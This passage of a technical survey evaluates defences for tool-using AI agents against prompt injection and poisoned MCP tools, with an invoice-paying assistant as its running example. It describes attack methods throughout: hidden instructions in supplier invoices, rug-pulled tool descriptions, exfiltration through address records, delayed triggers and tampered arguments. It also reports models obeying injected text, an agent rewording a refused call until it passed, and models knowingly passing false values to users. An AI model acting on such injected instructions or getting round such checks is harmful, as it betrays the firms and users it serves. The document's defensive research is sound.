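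*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". It doesn't require an attacker. In the paper's example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, combines it with public figures, and emails the summary to a distribution list. The paper cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a table that records, for every ordered pair of tools, whether one may run after the other. The firm could forbid `supplier_lookup` after `read_invoices` but still allow it before. They have not built the table, and its size grows with the square of the number of tools. An assistant with 47 tools would need 47² = 2,209 entries, far more than rules over tags need.

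### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and external communication gets it out. Almost any tool that contacts the internet can send data out, since a web request, an image address or a link for the user to click can contain stolen data. One tool may supply all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where the attacker could see them. Willison advises people who mix tools from different sources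 to avoid combining all three entirely.

The invoice assistant's four tags are not enough to apply this rule, because none of them records exposure to untrusted content. Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* has a tag for each part of the trifecta. Before an agent starts, the program combines the tags of all the agent's tools and, by default, refuses to start the agent if all three are present. Two tools can be enough, as in the documentation's sample, where `web_fetch` is tagged for untrusted input and external communication and `read_file` for private data. Together, `supplier_lookup` and `read_invoices` would also have all three tags.

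Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond stolen data. An agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and cannot restart with an empty context, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the host should check them in another reliable way. Changing things includes making payments, so the rule covers diverted payments as well as leaks.

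Under the rule, the invoice assistant processes untrustworthy input whenever it reads an invoice, because suppliers write the text.

| Task | Untrustworthy input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or external communication | Can it run unattended? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Look up a supplier whose name the bookkeeper types | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
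| Check invoices against the outside register | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay this week's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows how much the rule restricts the assistant. Paying invoices is the assistant's most useful job, and even the smallest grant that allows it, {`private-data`, `spending`}, has all three properties.

Meta describes several ways to remove a property. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. An agent can also change properties during a session, as long as it can't change back. The invoice assistant could look up the firm's regular suppliers, then permanently lose `network` before it reads the invoices or any other private data. The attacker's text would still be in the context, but the assistant could no longer send anything out.

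Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### AGENTCAP's forbidden combinations

AGENTCAP lets a policy's author write such rules directly, by assigning permissions to groups and listing the groups that an agent may not hold together. Its policy engine issues a token for each permitted call and applies these rules as the last of seven conditions for issuing one. This check takes 0.6 microseconds, and in a controlled test it blocked both prohibited combinations that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried.

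AGENTCAP turns a rule that names more than two groups into a ban on every pair. If the firm listed the three parts of the lethal trifecta in one rule, the assistant could not combine any two of them, a much stricter limit than Willison or Meta recommends. The rules also cover only tokens that the agent holds at the same time. A token for reading invoices may expire after 30 seconds, but the invoices remain in the model's context. Unless the host also counts expired tokens, an agent could read the invoices, wait, and then get a token to send them.

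AGENTCAP also has an analyzer that examines the whole policy before deployment. It classifies every pair of permissions as allowed or forbidden and finds the largest set an agent could hold at once. It then looks for two kinds of mistake:

- **Too permissive:** an agent could hold access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside.
- **Too strict:** the rules prevent a legitimate task from getting the permissions it needs.

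A customer service policy with 8 permissions forbade 6 of the 28 possible pairs, and the analyzer found no way to combine sensitive data with external communication. But it found that no agent could ever use `delete_customer`, because the policy required another permission first and also banned holding the two together. After the researchers corrected a similar error in a banking policy with 11 permissions, the analyzer found that 9 of the 55 pairs were forbidden and confirmed that all six declared tasks could finish.

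The invoice firm could make the same mistake. Its rule for `pay_invoice` requires a valid token for `read_invoices`, so if someone also banned holding `private-data` and `spending` together, the assistant could never pay anyone. The analyzer would catch this only if the firm had declared its permissions and tasks correctly. The analyzer also does not examine what data the agent sends.

### ChainCaps: limits that travel with the data

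ChainCaps attaches the rule to the data. Each value has a budget, which here means the set of destinations it may still reach. A destination combines an operation with a scope, such as sending data to one web address or writing files in one folder. When a tool t produces an output y from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the output's budget is:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the tool's pass-through policy, the largest set of destinations its outputs may have. ChainCaps allows a value to go to a destination only if every value it was derived from may go there.

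Suppose the assistant summarizes the invoices together with a public entry from the company register:

| | Bookkeeper's screen | Reports folder | Lookup provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Register entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarizing tool's pass-through policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summary | Yes | No | No |

The last row is the intersection of the other three:

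B(summary) = {screen, provider} ∩ {screen, folder} ∩ {screen, folder, provider} = {screen}

The assistant can show the summary to the bookkeeper. If it tries to send the summary to `supplier_lookup`, ChainCaps refuses, because the invoices themselves could not be sent there. Passing the summary through more tools would not help, since an intersection never adds destinations. Jiang and colleagues prove that this holds unless someone explicitly grants an exception.

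The model usually writes the arguments of a call, and it may have drawn on anything in its context. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole context and applies it to everything the model generates. This is safe but can block legitimate calls. Once the assistant has read the invoices, for example, it cannot send even a supplier's name to the lookup provider. The host can issue a signed exception for one request, or start a new session with an empty context. In a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios, resetting the context budget between tasks cut the share wrongly blocked from 45% to 20%.

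Jiang and colleagues implemented ChainCaps as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, and tested it on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, three times each. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a forbidden destination or helped authorize an action there.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
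| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the successful attacks used instructions hidden in content or moved data where the proxy could not monitor it, for example by writing a script that ran later.

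These results depend on good manifests. For ChainCaps, a manifest lists where data comes from, which destinations a tool can reach, and its pass-through policy. In a separate test, the researchers varied who wrote them:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

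Poor manifests let most attacks through and broke half the legitimate work. The checklist restored most of the protection, so a small firm might manage without an expert.

ChainCaps assumes that the manifests are accurate, that every relevant call passes through the proxy, and that the proxy can track the data as it moves. It does not protect against a compromised server. If the manifest for `supplier_lookup` described it as a calculation on the firm's own computer, the proxy would have no basis for blocking invoices sent to it. The firm should write or review that manifest itself.

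### CaMeL: planning before reading

ChainCaps lets one model read everything and then restricts what it can send. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the design to his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but cannot call tools.

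For the supplier check, the plan might look like this:

```python
invoices = read_invoices("this month")
name = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier's name", invoices)
result = supplier_lookup(name)
```

Hidden text in an invoice cannot add a call to `pay_invoice`, because the privileged model never reads the invoices. But the text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong name, or a list of invoice totals instead of a name. Willison's original design had this weakness.

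CaMeL addresses this by labeling every value with its sources and permitted readers. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the program that runs the plan passes these labels to a policy just before each tool call. If the lookup provider is not a permitted reader of the invoices, the policy blocks any call that would send it data extracted from them, including an honest supplier's name, as ChainCaps also does.

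*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measures how much separating the models and controlling the data each contribute on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not appear in the plan, so separating the models was generally enough. Stopping the attack in the other 47 depended on controlling the data. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs of ordinary tasks, about half as many as without the checks.

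Other tests also found a substantial loss of usefulness. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks from all four parts of AgentDojo, using Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 and blocked 26. The remaining 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model would probably fix many of those failures, but not the blocked tasks.

An agent can complete some of the blocked tasks if its program may explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues built an agent with this option, and it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

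CaMeL's policies look at one call at a time, so they do not naturally express a rule about order. CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can state the two-tool rule from the start of this section as:

AG(call `read_invoices` ⇒ AG ¬call `supplier_lookup`)

AG means "at every step, on every path through the plan". If a plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model where, and the model can write another plan. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly plans that CaMeL could not catch.

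Tracking labels through a program is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a plan sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the firm's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable is never changed, so it stays public and the plan can send it out. Anyone who reads it can then infer that the balance isn't low.

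### AGATE: matching copied text

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks data without restructuring the agent. It adds a gate to the program that runs the agent. For each call that crosses a protected boundary, the gate separately checks whether the agent has authority to take the action and whether the material may go to that destination. Permission to use a tool satisfies only the first check.

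To answer the second, AGATE works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a file, web page or tool result, AGATE records the source and stores fingerprints of its text in 12-character pieces.
2. When the agent proposes to send something out, AGATE compares the outgoing text with those fingerprints.
3. If it finds a match, it applies the operator's source policy, which sets out where material from each source may go.

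In one attack, a maintenance guide tells the agent to copy a "checksum" from a file into an internet address record. An outsider who controls the address can then read the value, which may be a stolen password. AGATE can recognize the password even if it doesn't look like one, because it checks where the text came from.

AGATE's matching has the opposite weakness to ChainCaps's context budget. It could catch invoice lines that the assistant copied into a lookup, but it could miss a paraphrase or a translation. The researchers saw such a failure in a simulated mailbox task. AGATE refused a permanent deletion that relied on a forged approval, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and AGATE allowed the next request.

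Matching also blocks legitimate work that copies text. Six of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios contained at least one refusal. Five of the eight refusals involved legitimate reuse of content, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the policy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those tasks failed because of the refusals. They also did not compare attack success with and without AGATE on the same system, so its benefit is less certain than that of ChainCaps.

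### Choosing between rules over tags and rules over data

A rule over tags is easy to understand, and a host can apply it before the task begins. The model can't get around it by rewording the data, because the agent never has the dangerous combination. But the rule treats all uses of a combination alike. A ban on `private-data` with `network` blocks both a lookup of one supplier's name and a transfer of the whole ledger. Bernstein's check likewise treats a comment on a public issue the same as one on a private issue.

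Rules over data can make such distinctions, but only if the host knows which data influenced each call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports a test of how well FIDES, a system that labels values by secrecy and trustworthiness, detects this influence. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action indirectly, and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which the data had no influence. The paper's own system missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm in the same cases, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in another group, where several sources covered similar subjects.

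Tracking can be more reliable if the agent has to write code that a compiler checks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts classified data in a container that the agent's code can process but not open. The agent can ask for a summary, which stays in the container, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to send the contents out. This depends on someone writing suitable interfaces for the tools, which is a lot to ask of a small firm.

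Labels that can only become stricter also tend to leave an agent unable to finish its task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue after a refusal. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tool calls to separate agents can also reduce how much useful work data rules block.

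Dividing the work between two agents is probably the best choice for the invoice firm, and it needs only a rule over tags. The first agent has `private-data` and lists the suppliers on this month's invoices. The bookkeeper checks that the list contains only names and gives it to the second agent, which has `network` and starts with an empty context. The second agent can call `supplier_lookup` any number of times, but it has no invoices to send.

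## Measured effect on attacks and on useful work

A permission system should stop attacks without stopping the user's work. Researchers usually measure both on benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks and attacks. AGENTCAP and ToolFence, which check the tool calls an agent proposes, have results on the well-known benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and MCPTox, of which only MCPTox contains a poisoned tool.

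### What the three benchmarks test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing them within each workplace gives 629 attacks, and a later version has 949. The attacker's text is in something the agent reads during the task, such as an email or a web page. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent did what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, or both. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as if the user had requested it, to check that the agent can do it.

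*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,054 attacks that use 17 tools a user might want and 62 an attacker might want. Some attacks cause direct harm and others steal private data. InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDojo because the model starts with a poisoned tool result, so it doesn't have to plan a task.

Both benchmarks poison only the content that the tools return, not the tools themselves. This is like a fraudster's invoice reaching the invoice assistant through `read_invoices`.

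*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has 1,348 test cases, in which a poisoned tool is added to an agent's list of legitimate tools from 45 real MCP servers. In some cases, the poisoned description tells the agent to call an unrelated tool, such as one that reads a private login key before any file operation. In others, it tells the agent to change an argument of a call the user wants, such as the recipient of an email. Changing an argument succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds of attack that called another tool. This is a problem for capability tags, because a task that sends email must have the tag for sending email.

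The poisoned tool in MCPTox never runs. MCPTox scored the call the model proposed, and counted an attack as a success only if that call misused a legitimate tool. It counted attempts to call the poisoned tool itself as failures, and these made up 18.9% of all failures. For the attacker behind `supplier_lookup`, such a call could be a success, because its arguments go to the attacker's server.

### Attacks that need no extra tool

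Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple form of per-task grant, in which the model chose the tools it needed before reading any outside content and the host hid the rest. This lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. The defense could not help in the 17% of test cases where the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack.

Li and colleagues, who developed ToolFence, sorted the same 629 attacks by the tool calls they require. They found that 524 need a tool the task does not use, while 85 need only the task's own tools with different arguments. The other 20 involve no malicious tool call that could be compared. The 85 are unevenly distributed:

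| Workplace | Attacks | Attacks that need only the task's own tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office suite | 240 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Slack | 105 | 19 (18.1%) |
| Travel agency | 140 | 6 (4.3%) |
| Bank | 144 | 42 (29.2%) |

The bank is the closest match to the invoice assistant. Even a perfect choice of tools for each task would leave 29% of the attacks there possible, though not all would succeed. Granting tools by tag could leave more, since one tag may cover several tools.

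### Results for AGENTCAP, Progent and ToolFence

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on the later version of AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, and on all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks. They ran each test with and without AGENTCAP on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. They also made 51 attack-free tasks from InjecAgent's material. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, they compared AGENTCAP with *Progent* (2025), a system in which a language model can write the policy for each request.

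Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, MCPTox, Agent Security Bench and AgentLAB. Their version of Agent Security Bench combines poisoned content with poisoned memories from earlier tasks. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records, so that the harmful step seems to follow from a series of legitimate ones. They also tested a tool filter similar to AgentDojo's.

In this table, the arrows go from the undefended agent to the protected one. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

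| System | Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Change without attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 |
| AGENTCAP | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% | −3.9 |
| AGENTCAP | InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% | −2.0 |
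| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Similar to AGENTCAP | 73.6% → 59.6% | −13.4 |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 55.2% → 62.1% | −2.0 |
| ToolFence | MCPTox | Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 43.4% → 56.2% | −1.8 |
| ToolFence | Agent Security Bench | Qwen3-max | 40.2% → 4.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% | −4.3 |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 35.1% → 50.3% | −1.3 |
| Tool filter | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 1.5% | 55.2% → 46.2% | −18.0 |
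| Tool filter | MCPTox | Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 10.1% | 43.4% → 40.3% | −18.0 |

The change within each row is meaningful because the agent faced the same tasks and attacks with and without the defence. Readers can also compare AGENTCAP with Progent, and ToolFence with the tool filter.

AGENTCAP and ToolFence can't be ranked from these figures. They were tested with different models, and AGENTCAP faced 949 AgentDojo attacks in one style, while ToolFence faced 609, with results averaged over six styles. These differences may partly explain why the undefended agents started from such different rates. Li and colleagues used only 150 MCPTox cases and adapted them to run in a sandbox, so their undefended rate of 38.1% isn't a repeat of the 36.5% average that Wang and colleagues found across 20 model settings.

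Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition in the AGENTCAP evaluation only once. The drop in successful attacks is much too large to be chance, but the effect on ordinary work is less certain. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed three fewer of the 97 tasks (a 3.1-point drop), and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer (7.2 points).

Protection hardly changed how many user tasks were completed under attack on AgentDojo, partly because an attacked agent often completes both the user's task and the attacker's. Without protection, GPT-4o completed the user's task in 73.6% of attacked runs and the attacker's goal in 45.6%. These rates add up to 119.2%, so it must have done both in at least 19% of runs. A user who checked only whether their task was done would have missed those attacks.

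Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from the tool descriptions and the text of the user tasks. They fixed the policies before the test and included no rules against particular attack texts, so they did not tune the policies to the results. But they knew the tasks in advance, and a firm writing a policy for future requests would not have that information.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 may also be partly due to the model itself. Some attacks on GPT-4o got through gaps in the policies, and others only needed the agent to write certain text in its answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe no changes to the policies between models, so the same gaps probably existed for GPT-5.4, but these particular attacks did not exploit them.

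Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed only 66 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with AGENTCAP's 76. GPT-4o wrote Progent's policies during the test, and they often blocked legitimate calls by allowing only the argument values GPT-4o had predicted. The comparison therefore partly reflects who wrote the policies, since researchers who had read all the tasks wrote AGENTCAP's, while GPT-4o is an old model and saw one request at a time.

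Progent can also have a model update the policy during a task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result may cause these updates to loosen restrictions. The paper also describes hand-written policies as error-prone, even though Progent includes programs that check them for certain mistakes.

**ToolFence.** The results were similar on the other three models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 27B. Across all four models, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and 6.1% to 10.1% of MCPTox attacks did. When there was no attack, ToolFence lowered the task completion rate by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Attacks succeeded most often on AgentLAB, at rates of 20.1% to 38.3% on the three models that could finish it.

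In a test on Llama 3.3, Li and colleagues removed the model that can approve missing permissions. The attack success rate stayed about the same (5.1% before, 4.8% after), but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

Of the systems in the table, the tool filter is the closest to a grant of capability tags with no limits on arguments. It stopped most attacks on AgentDojo and MCPTox but lost 18 points of ordinary work on each. Much of that loss probably comes from the model leaving out tools it later needed. PRISM, which finds out by experiment which tools a task requires, lost only about one point on its own tests. A better choice of grant could therefore greatly reduce the loss from this kind of defence.

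Li and colleagues also measured what each further check adds. They collected 285 unauthorized calls and applied four checks, one after another:

| Checks applied | Unauthorized calls allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The tool | 254 (89.1%) |
| Also the source of each argument | 231 (81.1%) |
| Also the stage of the task | 118 (41.4%) |
| Also the number of uses | 5 (1.8%) |

The full set of checks still allowed all 227 legitimate calls. The first row makes a check on tools alone look worse than it would be in practice, because the researchers added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated a permitted action. The table is better evidence that the four checks catch different things than of how often each kind of attack occurs.

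The delay depends mostly on whether a system calls another model. AGENTCAP's checks don't call one, so they add almost no time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not report the time for whole tasks, which would include any extra steps the agent takes after a refusal. On 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, which has one model plan the task before another reads outside content, took 81.7 seconds.

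### AgentBound against malicious servers

AgentBound, the sandbox that enforces a manifest, is the only one of these systems whose tests ran malicious server code. It stopped three of five malicious servers. Bühler and colleagues then tested it on ten servers that a developer had deliberately made insecure for security training. It stopped the attacks on six, missed those on three, and stopped only some on the tenth, which combined several kinds of attack.

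The attacks the sandbox stopped include the weather tool's rug pull. The tool's changed description contained an instruction to retrieve secret keys from a configuration file, but the sandbox blocked access to that file. Of the three attacks it missed, two only put instructions into the model's context, and the third exploited a flaw in a server without touching files, the network or anything else the sandbox controls.

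The test was small, and the researchers wrote the manifests for the ten training servers by hand while testing. They also did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete with AgentBound, so its effect on useful work is unknown.

On Linux, a Google Maps server took 395 milliseconds to start in the sandbox and 76 without it. Few users would notice the difference, because an agent usually starts a server once and then uses it many times, and the sandbox adds almost no delay to each operation.

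### Attempts and completed actions

An attack succeeds when the model attempts the harmful call and nothing stops it. Mellafe Zuvic reports a 27-model test that measured only attempts, with mean rates of 0.603 for cost-optimized models and 0.189 for flagships. The tools were simulated, so no call could do real damage.

The averages combine very different results. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the unauthorized call every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Both groups included models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no margin of error for the averages.

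The wording of an attack also affects how often a model attempts the call. In a separate experiment, Mistral Large attempted it in 2.7% of trials when the injected text was a crude request, and in 45.9% when the text described the call as necessary for the user's task. A low rate against crude attacks therefore doesn't show that a model will resist better-worded ones.

MCPTox also counts attempts, based on the call the model proposes, while AgentDojo counts completed actions. The two counts differ greatly when a permission system is in place. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air each attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused every one, so the attempt rate was 100% and the completion rate was 0%. AGENTCAP's zeros likewise do not mean that GPT-5.4 ignored the attackers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a benchmark, WASP, that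 makes a related distinction between partial progress toward the attacker's goal and reaching it.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models are safer. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack in MCPTox, because they followed the poisoned instructions more competently. In the 27-model test, flagship models were safer on average. MCPTox tested mostly older models and used different attacks, so both findings could be right. Either way, a firm that uses a cheap model probably depends more on its enforcement point.

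### What the tests leave out

Newer benchmarks come closer to testing a real poisoned tool. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran malicious tools through MCP in 2,000 test cases, then checked whether the tools had changed or exposed anything in the agent's workspace. Across ten models and 12 kinds of attack, the average attack success rate was 40.4%. In the most successful kind, at 76.5%, the tool requests an argument it doesn't need, such as the model's name. GPT-5 supplied the argument in 98.75% of those cases. The task may well permit the agent to call that tool, so a check on tags alone would not stop the attack.

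MCP Security Bench tested a program that detects suspicious calls, not a permission system. The detector lowered the average attack success rate to 28.7%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 56.5% to 48.9%. *MCPSecBench* (2025) also uses malicious servers and includes two existing defences. Either benchmark would test AGENTCAP or ToolFence against poisoned tools more directly than AgentDojo does.

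None of the benchmark results above measure how much money an attacker makes. In one of AgentDojo's banking attacks, the attacker tells the agent to send them as much money as possible, but the benchmark records only whether the attack succeeded. A defence that limited the theft to $50 could get the same score as one that let the attacker empty the account. A firm choosing a spending limit would want to know the average loss per attack, including small thefts that succeed often.

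These tests also give little evidence about policies written by ordinary administrators, because researchers or language models wrote the policies and manifests. The closest evidence is from ChainCaps, which limits where data may go. In one test, expert manifests blocked every attack and naive ones blocked 27.3%. If AGENTCAP depends as much on the policy writer's skill, a small firm could get much worse results than those in the table.

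The third gap is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the policy. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a known attack but fails against one designed to beat it. In their tests, even choosing the best of four attack wordings for each task raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers to future work. AgentLAB's attacks are more sophisticated because they were refined automatically, but they were refined against a different model, and their text was final before ToolFence was tested on them.

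ScopeGate survived 40 rounds against a model that could read its reasons for refusing, and APEX, which fixes a contract for each task in advance, withstood attacks adapted to it on three benchmarks. Neither test covers an attack that Debenedetti and colleagues describe for agents that keep the same context between tasks. The injected text tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task that needs the right tools. The invoice assistant could read this text while summarizing invoices, when it has no permission to spend, and act on it when the bookkeeper later asks it to pay them.

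## What a poisoned tool can still take within its permissions

The attacker behind `supplier_lookup` can make money from calls that the policy allows, even if the invoice firm's tags are accurate, each task gets the smallest grant that works, and the enforcement point refuses every call outside the grant. This remaining income is the residual gain.

### A model of the attacker's profit

A simple model shows which defences reduce the residual gain. It is an illustration and does not come from a published study:

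profit = N × u × s × g(G) − c

- N is the number of installations.
- u is the chance that a given installation uses the tool in a relevant task.
- s is the chance that the agent then does what the attacker wants.
- g(G) is what the attacker earns from each success when the task has grant G.
- c is the attacker's cost of building and promoting the tool.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes attackers who want the largest total profit across many victims, so even a low success rate can pay. A tool that fools one agent in a hundred is a poor way to attack a particular firm, but it could still make money if many agents use it.

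Least privilege acts mainly on g. Luo and colleagues, who developed PRISM, say that it does not prevent prompt injection and only reduces what an attacker can reach afterwards. Least privilege can also lower u, since an assistant without the `network` tag never calls `supplier_lookup`. It has little effect on s when the attack is a false answer, because the permissions granted don't affect whether the model accepts that answer.

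As an invented example, suppose 1,000 firms install a poisoned tool, 2% of them use it in a payment task, and the agent complies in 10% of those cases. That makes two successful attacks. Each firm has $50,000 in its account, and the attacker spent $15,000.

| What the grant allows | Most the attacker can take per success | Total from two successes | Profit after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `spending` with no limits | $50,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 |
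| Three payments of up to $2,000 each | $6,000 | $12,000 | −$3,000 |
| Payments only to verified payees | $0 | $0 | −$15,000 |

The last row assumes the attacker is not on the payee list. A dishonest supplier that the firm has already verified could still take the whole $50,000, or $6,000 if the firm also capped the payments.

In the second row, the caps turn a profitable attack into a losing one. But an attacker who adapted an existing tool for $5,000 would still make $7,000, and low costs seem realistic because most malicious skills on ClawHub were near-copies. The caps discourage the attacker only if most firms use them, because one firm's caps protect its own account but hardly change the attacker's total earnings. The default settings in popular hosts therefore probably matter more for deterrence than any single firm's policy.

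Commissions are different. Suppose a tool earns $30 for each customer it refers, with 10,000 installations, 5% use and full compliance:

10,000 × 0.05 × 1 × $30 = $15,000 before costs

None of the limits in the table would reduce these earnings, because the tool never spends the user's money. Full compliance is a generous assumption, because it means every user who sees the link becomes a paying customer. If one in ten did, the tool would earn $1,500.

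### Data the tool needs

A tool has to receive some data to do its job, and its provider can keep a copy. That data might be supplier names or, as with `postmark-mcp`, every email sent through the tool.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) examined 10,655 MCP servers and found privacy-related information in 6,657 of them (62.5%). In 1,317 servers (12.4%), such information was at risk of leaking through replies, logs or outgoing connections. These risks are in the servers' code, and many may come from carelessness. This kind of analysis also can't show what a provider does with data it has properly received.

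The firm can reduce g by sending less. If a lookup needs only a supplier's registration number, the agent should not send the invoice as well. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) applies this idea to AP2, the payment protocol that records a user's constraints in signed mandates. AP2's sample shopping agent gets payment methods from the user's wallet by giving it an email address. In 45 of 50 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, instructions in a merchant's product description made the agent look up a different person's payment methods.

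Their defence, A-VIP, replaces the email address with a single-use token tied to the session, the merchant and the contents of the cart, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the account identifier. This works because a merchant needs the payment but not the identifier. It would not have helped with `postmark-mcp`, because an email tool has to receive the message to send it.

### False and biased answers

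A false answer can be worth more than the data in the question. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often agents believe one. They gave 14 models altered results from a web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran calculations. These are the average rates at which agents repeated a plausible error in their final answer:

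| Source of the error | All questions | Questions the model had answered correctly without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the error about half the time. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or stated the correct value, and then gave the user the false value without a warning.

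These rates are rough estimates of s for false answers. But they measure how often a false answer is believed, and attackers earn money only if it leads to something that pays them.

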